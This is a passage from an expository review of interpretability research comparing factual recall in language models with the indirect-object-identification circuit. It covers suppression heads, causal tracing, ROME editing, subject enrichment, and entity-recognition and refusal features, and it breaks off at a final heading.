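A falling score does not prove either kind of suppression. Kukreja and colleagues tested facts and IOI sentences in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, and found heads that supported the right answer less when an irrelevant sentence came first. Most of the loss came from the heads contributing less from the question itself, and little came from the irrelevant sentence lowering the answer's score. Stopping heads in the middle layers from attending to the irrelevant text raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17, while restoring the outputs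 they had without that text recovered between 41 and 90 percent of the lost logit. These heads' attention to the irrelevant text explained little of the loss, even though adding that text caused it.

### How close the match has to be

The claim that recall works like IOI can mean that the same heads perform both tasks, that different heads carry out the same causal steps, or only that the parts have similar roles.

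Overlap between the heads in two circuits is hard to interpret. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared circuits in GPT-2 small by running each circuit on another circuit's task. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other", shared 58 percent of their combined components. On a scale where a task's own circuit scores 1, the category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. Because the same overlap produced such different scores, Hanna et al. recommend counting shared components and also testing whether one circuit can do the other's task.

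Some overlap also exists between almost any two tasks. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and every circuit included every MLP. In GPT-2 small, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, identified nine components, mostly in the first three layers, that supported all twelve tasks they tested, while a set of late heads specific to IOI supported IOI but not the recall of capitals. Even a shared head may do different work in each task, since *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that such heads often produce a different output for each.

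Finding that factual recall uses different heads would not refute the analogy either. The heads for IOI can change during training while the algorithm stays the same, and two tasks in one model could likewise use separate sets of heads for the same steps. The claim that the two tasks share the same steps is the most useful version to test, because experiments can contradict its predictions about attention and copying.

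In the loosest version of the analogy, early components process the prompt, something works against the wrong answers, and late components write the right one. Almost any circuit fits that description. After "The keys on the cabinet", a model could be said to detect a plural, suppress "is" and write "are". Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 should continue with a number above 32, which could be described as detecting 32, suppressing the numbers up to 32 and writing one of the rest. But Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, traced this number task in GPT-2 medium and found that attention heads bring the start year to the last position, where MLPs do most of the comparison. Only 3 of the 18 components in that circuit also belong to the IOI circuit.

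The "suppress" part of the description would be true of any model if a lower probability counted as suppression. Softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1, so a head that only raises the score of "Paris" also lowers the probability of "Lyon", "Rome" and about 50,000 other tokens.

### A precedent: names and coloured objects

Merullo and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this sort, between IOI and a task called Colored Objects. In their version, the prompt first gives a solved example with other objects, then lists three objects and their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. As in IOI, the answer is in the prompt and the model has to choose it from a few candidates.

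They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on the new task. The larger model preferred the right name in all 1,000 of their IOI sentences. On Colored Objects it always chose one of the three colours in the question, but it was right only 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

For each task, the researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching and kept the most important 2 percent of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 were in both, an overlap of 78 percent. The same mover heads copied names in one task and colours in the other, and many of the same heads responded to repetition. The overlap depends on the cutoff for including a head in a circuit, and the researchers don't claim their measure is definitive.

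The seven heads that differed are more informative. In IOI, GPT-2 medium uses three S-inhibition heads and a negative head, 19.1. This negative head helps more than those in GPT-2 small because it attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John". For Colored Objects, the model instead relies on three heads called content gatherers. They attend mainly to the object in the question, such as "pencil", and bring information about it to the last position, where the movers use it to find the right colour. Stopping the content gatherers from reading the question reduced accuracy to 35 percent, close to guessing. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left it at 49.9 percent.

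The second "John" in IOI therefore marks a name to avoid, while the second "pencil" in Colored Objects helps the model find the colour to copy. By the four conditions above, the two algorithms differ despite the 78 percent overlap. Colored Objects has a copying step like IOI's, but its detection step points to the right candidate, and attention suppression does not help the model choose.

The S-inhibition heads were still active during Colored Objects. They attended to the colours in the question and to the answer of the solved example, but they did not favour the wrong colours over the right one. Replacing their outputs by path patching improved the logit difference by 1 to 3 percent, so they slightly reduced performance. The negative head put most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which often means that a head is idle, and typically gave the colours less than 5 percent.

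Merullo and colleagues then tested what would happen if these heads attended to the right places. At the last position, they forced each head to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head | 78.1% |
| Three S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change introduced no new mistakes. To see how the S-inhibition heads had helped, the experimenters examined the movers on prompts the model had already got right. The movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 percent, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7 percent, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from attention suppression. One of the three S-inhibition heads, head 12.3, also directly lowered the scores of the colours it attended to, but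 too weakly to explain the improvement. The negative head worked by output suppression, lowering the score of whatever it attended to. The two kinds of suppression raised accuracy by similar amounts, so accuracy alone could not have distinguished them.

The experimenters had to know which colours were wrong before they could direct the heads to them. Their result shows that the link from the S-inhibition heads to the movers works on a very different kind of prompt, but the unmodified model does not use this link to solve Colored Objects. The authors speculate that information about which object the question concerns reaches the last position too late for the S-inhibition heads to use it. A similar experiment on facts could show that a model can suppress wrong answers this way, but showing that it normally does so would require a separate experiment on the unmodified model.

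The overlap in individual heads does not hold up in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task and found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL acted as movers on both tasks, and a fifth acted as a negative head on both. These preliminary checks covered only the last stage of the circuit.

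Evidence from newer models is mixed. In the 2025 study by Hanna and colleagues, the circuits for IOI, Colored Objects and a third task, tracking which object is in which box, had an average overlap of 0.27, compared with a median of 0.11 for all pairs of tasks. Capital recall was not part of that group. But when the researchers ran the circuits on one another's tasks, the group was much less distinct. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found that recalling capitals involves some of the same movers as IOI but very different early stages.

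### IOI and factual recall across architectures

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) measured IOI and factual recall in two model families. Each attention head in Pythia computes its own keys and values, while groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share them to save memory, a design called grouped-query attention. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to eliminate 80 percent of the model's performance. The facts included capitals, chemical symbols and dates. Venkatesh tested each model on the facts it could recall and, separately, on only those that all three models in the family could recall.

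| Model | IOI | Facts this model knew | Facts the whole family knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Pythia, removing a few heads was enough to ruin IOI, but Venkatesh had to remove 135 of Pythia-160M's 144 heads to do the same damage to factual recall. The counts are not quite comparable, because he measured IOI by logit difference and recall by accuracy. The recall counts also vary with the choice of facts. Pythia-6.9B needed 4 removals on one set and 93 on the other. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper gives one removal in its results table and eight in its discussion.

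Qwen2.5 seems to offer better support for the analogy. In the 1.5B model, head 6 of layer 0 was the most important head for both tasks. Removing it moved the IOI logit difference from 1.37 to −1.03, so the model preferred the wrong name. Removing the keys and values that this head shares with its group cut accuracy on facts to 1.7 percent. In the 7B model, the top heads for the two tasks were different but belonged to the same group in layer 0. But in the 0.5B model, they were 19 layers apart.

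This is weak evidence for shared steps. A single removal in Qwen2.5 can disable a whole group of heads, six in the 1.5B model and seven in the 7B model, so part of the concentration comes from the models' architecture. The shared head is also in layer 0, where attention comes before every MLP, so it reads only the initial token vectors and cannot copy an answer that a later MLP retrieves. It may prepare the tokens in a way that both tasks need, like the early components that Zhang and colleagues found to support all twelve tasks they studied. The controls removed heads in other layers, so they do not rule out that damage to layer 0 harms the model in general.

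Venkatesh measured how concentrated the circuits are, but did not test whether the heads detect a wrong candidate, suppress attention to it or copy the remaining one. He also cautions that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data and methods as well as in attention, so the contrast between the families may have causes other than attention.

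## How a fact is retrieved from early to late layers

Counting the heads that a model needs for recall, as Venkatesh did, does not show what those heads do. Other researchers have followed individual facts through the layers, and most of them describe the same sequence of stages. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the right answer is "basketball", the sequence is:

1. In the first layers, attention heads copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Neither word alone is enough to identify the player.
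2. In the early and middle layers, MLPs at "Jordan" add information about the player to the vector there, such as his sport. This is subject enrichment.
3. Attention heads bring information about the relation, "plays the sport of", to the last position.
4. In later layers, attention heads at the last position read the vector at "Jordan" and write "basketball".

The second and third stages happen at different positions, so they can overlap. This account comes mainly from three studies published in 2022 and 2023, whose main experiments used models with at most 6 billion parameters. Later work on newer models supports the general outline but complicates almost every stage.

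### Causal tracing and the subject's last token

Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored clean states one at a time, which helped most at the last position in the final layers and at the subject's last token in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising because the model is about to make its prediction there. At the subject's last token, restoring the state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

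The MLPs seemed to account for most of this second effect. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last position.

Because a restored state includes the output of earlier layers, Meng and colleagues ran a second test. They restored a clean state at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. An early state therefore helps only if the middle MLPs can process it, while a state from a higher layer already includes their output. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such pattern.

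From these results, they proposed that each middle-layer MLP receives a vector identifying the subject and adds stored properties of that subject. In their account, these additions accumulate, and attention in late layers copies the sum to the last token position. They also conjectured that any one of the middle-layer MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

To test this, they changed facts by editing a single MLP, a method they called ROME. It treats the MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key, the pattern of neuron activity for a subject, into a value, the output vector. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds the key k* for "Space Needle" and a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix to

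$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text and helps limit damage to other memories. Λ is the vector that makes the new matrix map k* exactly to v*. On a standard set of 10,000 edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

That success is weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact. Ordinary finetuning of one layer reached 99.6 percent on the same measure, and Geva and colleagues cite later work showing that edits can succeed in layers where causal tracing does not locate the fact. The tracing results are better evidence, but they depend on noise. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise exaggerates the MLP peak in the same model.

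### Enriching the subject and extracting the answer

Geva and colleagues studied how information moves from the subject to the prediction in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They tested each model on about 1,200 facts that it completed correctly.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" blocks the last position from attending to other parts of the prompt, nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked at earlier layers. Relation information therefore seems to reach the last position before subject information. The order was the same whether the prompt named the subject or the relation first.

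To see what the subject's vector contains by then, the researchers applied the logit lens at the subject's last token. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". To measure this over many subjects, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each one, removed common words, and calculated the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in the remaining text. This share, called the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. For the average of the subject's initial token vectors, it was only 4.1 percent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 percent in GPT-J, so later components must add most of the information.

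The early MLPs are the main source of the subject's attributes. Zeroing their outputs at the subject's last token, over ten consecutive layers, cut the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30 percent. Zeroing can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to facts, but the gap between the two effects is large.

The attributes rate measures whether tokens are related to the subject, not whether they are true of it. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", so an enriched vector can evidently contain wrong candidates alongside right ones.

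Something then has to select the answer. Geva and colleagues looked for extraction events, in which the top token in a layer's attention output at the last position was the one the model finally predicted. In GPT-2 XL, at least one layer did this for 68.2 percent of the facts. The equivalent figure for MLP outputs at the last position was 31.3 percent. Restricting what the last position could read lowered the attention figure:

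| What attention at the last position could read | Facts with an extraction event |
|---|---|
| The whole prompt | 68.2% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% |
| Only the subject's last token and the last position itself | 44.4% |

Two positions in the prompt are thus enough for about two thirds of the extraction events. The measure misses cases where several layers each raise the answer's score a little without putting it first, so attention may contribute to more than 68.2 percent of the facts.

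At extraction, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was 999.5, which is in the top 2 percent of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A few very low-ranked answers could have made this average worse. Attention therefore has to promote the answer over many candidates that the lens ranks higher, rather than simply pass on the top token. Some heads seem to store part of the fact in their own parameters.

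Extraction also depends on enrichment. Giving later attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers reduced the extraction rate by up to 50 percent. Using early vectors from the other positions reduced it less, which suggests that the rest of the prompt needs little processing before attention can use it.

### Athletes and their sports

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) studied a much narrower set of facts in more detail. They asked Pythia 2.8B which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays: baseball, basketball or American football. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 percent. Each prompt began with a solved example about golf, which made the model more accurate without favouring any of the three sports.

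Path patching backwards from the output identified a small number of heads that directly affected the choice of sport at the last position. The most important ones mainly attended to the last token of the athlete's name. The strongest, head 20 of layer 16 (16.20), writes the sport at the last position and also acts at the name, where several later heads read its output.

To test how much of the recall this head could account for, the team replaced everything after that point with a simple classifier. They built it from the head's W_OV and the unembedding vectors of the three sports, without training it on any athletes. It chose the right sport from the vector at the name 98 percent of the time. Accuracy was already about 90 percent at layer 6, so most of the lookup happens in the first fifth of the model's 32 layers.

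The next experiments separated assembling the name from looking up the sport. Replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages did little harm to the lookup. This left two layers that gather the name and a stack of MLPs that turn it into a representation of the athlete. For two-token names, the gathering step could be reduced to little more than adding a vector for the first name to one for the last name. The sport is hard to read from that sum, but the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 make it readable.

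This lookup hardly depends on the rest of the prompt. When the model's input was only a start marker and the name, the classifier still recovered the sport from the name's vector with slightly lower accuracy. With no context and no attention after layer 1, accuracy was 85 percent at layer 6 and reached 94 percent with more MLP layers included. Guessing among three sports would give about 33 percent.

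Nanda and colleagues therefore compare the early layers to an embedding table for whole names. Such a table would supply an athlete's sport whenever the name appeared, even if the prompt was not about sport.

The team could not explain how the MLPs perform the lookup. Their evidence ruled out the simplest possibility, that individual neurons recognise a combination of names and output all the known facts in one step. The lookup is spread over several layers, and patching the connections between those layers breaks it, so the layers are not just repeating the same calculation. In a later review, Nanda called the project's results "fairly negative" but still ranked its circuit analysis among the studies of recall he trusted most, though he admitted he was biased.

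The evidence for the stages is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how the second stage works. It also comes from one model and one relation with three possible answers. The filter may have kept some athletes whose sport the model predicted correctly without having stored it.

### Attention and MLPs in other model families

The first three studies ran their main experiments on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated several of the earlier tests on 17 models, using 100 correctly recalled facts. The models came from the GPT family, Meta's LLaMA, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and LLaMA and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1.

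In causal tracing at the subject's last token, early MLPs had the largest effects in most GPT and LLaMA models. In the Qwen models, including DeepSeek's versions, early attention had large effects as well. But a test like the one Meng and colleagues used to isolate the MLPs gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored a clean state while keeping either attention or the MLP corrupted, in the layer where that component's effect was most concentrated:

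| Model | Loss of effect without attention | Loss of effect without the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, MLPs dominate in all four models, and attention matters least in the two Qwen models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention because information can take another route when one layer fails. In a third test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token. Zeroing early attention substantially impaired recall in the Qwen models, while the early MLPs mattered most in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B.

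The evidence does not establish their conclusion that Qwen models store much of their factual knowledge in early attention. The third test measured how many of the 50 most likely next tokens resembled words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, not whether the model gave the right answer. Early attention also assembles multi-token names, so removing it could prevent the MLPs from recognising the subject even if the MLPs stored every fact.

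The results also do not split cleanly by model family. Early attention mattered in GPT-2 Large in the first test and in LLaMA-3.2-3B in the third, and results for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were inconsistent. Choe and colleagues do not determine the cause of the differences, but suggest that how a model splits names into tokens may contribute. The safest conclusion is that the balance between attention and MLPs at the subject varies from model to model, and the size of the difference depends on the test.

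### Several paths to the same fact

Even within one model, retrieving a fact does not seem to depend on a fixed set of layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looked for the shortest sequence of layers that had to process a subject before the model could answer. It tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 facts that the model completed correctly.

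Their first operation, locking, finds the point at which the subject needs no more processing. The experimenter takes the subject's vectors x after layer ℓ and uses them in place of the vectors at every later layer:

$$x_{\text{subject}}^{\ell+k} \leftarrow x_{\text{subject}}^{\ell} \quad \text{for every } k > 0$$

The rest of the model runs as usual. If the answer is still right, no layer after ℓ needs to change the subject's vectors. The researchers take the earliest layer that passes this test as the end of the path.

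The second operation, isolating, finds which of the earlier layers are necessary. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers also run the model on the same prompt about Bill Gates. They then send Merkel's vectors through a few chosen layers and use Gates's vectors in the skipped layers. If the model still outputs "German", Merkel's information was not necessary in the skipped layers. The search starts from the initial token vectors and makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the paper's example, a jump straight to layer 5 changes the answer to "English", but a jump to layer 4 preserves "German". The search can then continue from layer 4 to layer 8.

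To look for a second path, the researchers repeated the search but let it end at any layer in the model.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the first path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average steps in the first path, counting the initial vectors | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
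| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average steps in the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The early end of the first path and the need for several layers both fit the athlete study, in which the sport was mostly readable by layer 6. But two thirds of LLaMA's first paths skip no layers, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen's normal processing better than LLaMA's.

The paths are partly interchangeable. Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of a fact's first path to the end of its second and tested whether the combination still produced the answer. At least one new combination worked for 35.4 percent of the facts in LLaMA and 32.8 percent in Qwen. One layer in the first path can sometimes replace several in the second, or the reverse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact is stored in one place, and it may explain why edits succeed in so many layers.

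The experiments also suggest that later attention often reads more than a single finished vector. Replacing the subject's vectors with those of another subject after the end of the first path ruined the answer in more than 99 percent of cases, so the finished vector is necessary. But keeping only that vector and replacing all the earlier ones made the model fail in 44.5 percent of cases in LLaMA and 56.1 percent in Qwen. In many of these cases, later positions must also be reading the subject before its vector is complete. About 15 percent of all paths needed to pass on correct information as early as layer 0, which the researchers had not expected.

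The model also does not always form a recognisable version of the full name on the way. The researchers transferred vectors from the paths into a separate prompt meant to make the model write out the name. For names of more than one token, this worked at some point along the first path for only 12.9 percent of facts in LLaMA and 9.1 percent in Qwen. The model may still identify the subject in a form this method cannot decode.

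Filling the skipped layers with another subject's vectors could distort the results, so Hochman and colleagues repeated the search, filling them with the latest vector from the path instead. The path lengths hardly changed, but the new paths ended later, on average at layer 17.73 in LLaMA and 20.87 in Qwen. The search therefore gives a more stable estimate of how much processing a fact needs than of where that processing happens.

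Both operations test what a model can do when an experimenter changes it. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may never use the second paths in ordinary runs. Locking also tells us only when the subject's position has finished its part. A later component at the last position may still have to turn the information from the subject's position into the answer.

### Recall just before the prediction

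If later components can complete the recall, the model might not need to enrich the subject with that fact. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* for facts that models learn in finetuning, which is further training on new material. The paper appeared at the 2026 ICLR conference as *Dynamic Weight Grafting*.

One study finetuned Llama 3, Gemma, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL on facts about which actors had appeared together in made-up films. It then ran each original model with the finetuned parameters swapped in at chosen positions in the prompt. If the finetuned parameters are needed only at the first actor's name, the model loads the new fact there. If they are needed only at the last position, the model recalls the fact just before the prediction. Unlike patching, this method preserves what earlier layers have already added to the residual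 stream.

Using the finetuned parameters at both the first actor's name and the last position recovered all or nearly all of the finetuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else left performance close to zero. This supports the standard account, but either place was sometimes enough by itself. With the finetuned parameters only at the last position, Gemma had the right co-star among its five most likely tokens for 53 percent of the prompts, compared with 100 percent after full finetuning. With them only at the first actor's name, GPT-2 XL reached 28 percent. Recall at the last position was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in Pythia and GPT-2 XL, the two models closest to those in the earlier studies.

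Nief and colleagues next looked for the components that perform this late recall. Models that learn "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" often fail to complete the sentence when the names are reversed. The researchers finetuned one copy of each model on both orders and another on only one order. Both copies knew the form of the task, but only the first had learned the reversed facts. They then moved individual components from the first copy to the second at the last token position.

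In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the performance came from the MLPs and attention output matrices in the final quarter of the layers. An output matrix is the second half of W_OV, so it affects what a head writes. Moving the MLPs without the output matrices reduced accuracy by 29 percent in Gemma and 41 percent in Llama 3.

Geva and colleagues found attention more important than MLPs at the last position. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their method, which does not delete earlier computations. The facts also differ, and a short, intensive round of finetuning may store a fact differently from pretraining. Gentler finetuning did weaken both separate routes. The top-five measure is also lenient. Still, the study by Nief and colleagues shows that a model can produce a stored fact at the last position without first loading it at the subject.

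### How the stages compare with the IOI circuit

The last stage of the standard account is the most similar to the IOI circuit. Late attention heads read an earlier position and write the answer at the last position, as the mover heads do with "Mary". But the mover heads copy a word that is already in the prompt, whereas in factual recall the answer comes from earlier MLPs, from the head's own parameters, or, in late recall, from MLPs at the last position.

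The assembly of the name resembles IOI less closely, though IOI's previous token heads also copy information from one word to the next. This copying helps identify the name the model should not predict in IOI, whereas in factual recall it identifies the subject to look up.

Enrichment has no counterpart among the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. It adds candidate answers to the residual stream, and the tokens for Sukarno suggest that some of them are wrong. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", enrichment cannot detect which candidates are wrong, because the vector at "Jordan" contains no information about the words that follow. This reasoning does not apply to "The capital of France is", where the relation comes before the subject.

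These studies describe relation information at the last position as helping to select the right answer. It could act like the S-inhibition heads, since both can affect what later heads read. But the S-inhibition heads make the mover heads attend less to "John", and none of these studies found relation information making a head attend less to a wrong answer.

No stage in this account removes a rival candidate, but the experiments were not designed to find one. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer, which rises whether a component promotes that answer or lowers a rival. Extraction events record only the token that a layer promotes most, so they would miss a layer that only lowered wrong answers. The Google DeepMind team measured the difference between the right sport and another one, and noted that the heads they studied might be pushing the prediction towards the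 right sport or away from the wrong ones.

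## Whether recall begins with a detection step

In the IOI circuit, the duplicate token heads detect repetition by matching the second "John" with the first. No token repeats in "The capital of France is", so a detection step in recall would have to respond to something else.

The subject is the obvious place to look for a detection step. A model could detect which entity a name refers to, or whether it has facts about that entity. Researchers have found evidence of both, but the analogy also requires the signal to mark a wrong answer, as repetition marks "John" in the indirect object circuit.

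### Recognising which entity it is

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single MLP neurons that respond to one entity whatever the prompt asks about it. For each of 200 popular entities, they gave seven models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", then picked the neuron that fired most strongly and steadily at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, this neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99 percent of the entities.

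The experimenters then multiplied the activity of the Obama neuron by −3, which cut their measure of recall about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect. For the reverse test, they replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", gave that position an average entity vector, and switched on that entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among the five most likely tokens 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when they switched on another entity's neuron. They chose how strongly to activate the neuron separately for each entity, which may have inflated the result. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six models.

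These neurons are detectors, but they give the model access to facts about Obama and do not rule anything out. In this respect they are more like the second "pencil" in Colored Objects, which helps the model find the right colour, than like the second "John".

### Recognising whether the entity is known

A signal that an entity is unfamiliar is a better candidate, because it could work against an answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for one in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set:

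$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each direction d is called a feature, a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone.

The researchers asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. For each type of entity t, they scored every feature at the last token of the name by how much more often it was active on known entities:

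$$s_t = f_t(\text{known}) - f_t(\text{unknown})$$

Here f is the fraction of prompts on which the feature is active. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types, so a feature that worked only for songs would rank poorly. They searched for unknown-entity features the same way, with the sign reversed. The best features were in the middle layers, and scores levelled off around layer 9 in the smaller Gemma model.

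The known-entity feature in that model is active on "Michael Jordan", "San Francisco" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity feature was active 53 percent of the time and the known-entity feature 6 percent.

Famous names are also easier to predict from their first few tokens, so the features might only track predictability. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation between the features and the probability of the current token, at most 0.07 in any of the models. Their labels are still rough, since a model can guess an attribute of someone it has no facts about.

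To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers steered chat models by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream. Chat models are language models trained further to answer users and sometimes to admit ignorance. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the model had refused to answer a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but made up an answer after steering.

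The added vectors were large, about twice the length of the vector they changed. Removing the unknown-entity direction from everything the model writes to the residual stream also greatly reduced refusals, which is better evidence that the model normally uses this direction. The effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama. In Llama, adding the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

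### The effect on the heads that extract answers

The same study also examined how the features affect recall itself. In Gemma 2, it found late heads that read the subject and write its attributes at the last position, much like those in the studies of GPT-J and Pythia. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, head 18.5 of the smaller model reads his name and promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, while head 20.3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

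Both heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the end of a known name lowered the heads' attention to that name, and adding the known-entity direction at the end of an unknown name raised it. Ferrando and colleagues also compared the average change in attention across later heads with the change from each of ten random features. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons were statistically significant in the expected direction.

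| Model | Known-entity feature raised attention | Unknown-entity feature lowered attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

Gemma 2 9B may have shown only one significant result because of which feature was chosen, since the second-best unknown-entity feature significantly lowered attention in nine comparisons.

This resembles IOI in that an earlier signal reduces the attention of late heads, which should then extract less. But the signal is at the subject's own position, so Ferrando and colleagues suspect that it changes the keys there, whereas the S-inhibition heads in IOI change the movers' queries.

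A more serious difference is that the extraction heads attend less to the subject as a whole, while the movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". Less attention to Leonard's name would weaken both "Clippers" and "Raptors", just as less attention to "Australia" would weaken both "Canberra" and "Sydney". The reduction also occurs mainly when the model has little to recall, and these heads attend strongly to subjects the model knows.

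The study doesn't show that lower attention causes the refusals either. It measured the direction's effects on attention and on refusals separately, so the direction could cause refusals in some other way.

### A refusal that is active by default

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) studies a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses attribution graphs, which estimate, for a single prompt, how much each feature contributes to other features and to the output.

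The model does not recognise the name Michael Batkin. When the researchers asked which sport he plays in the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any chat prompt activate this group, so refusal seems to be the default. "Unknown name" features also activate it, and these too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

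For Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. Features specific to Jordan and a general pathway triggered by the word "sport" both support the answer "Basketball".

Interventions mostly supported this account. When Anthropic's researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects, and the researchers conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

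The random sports are the most useful result for the comparison with IOI, where suppression helps select the answer. Switching off the refusal for Batkin let the model answer but didn't favor any particular sport, so Jordan's sport has to come from another mechanism.

### Familiar names without the facts

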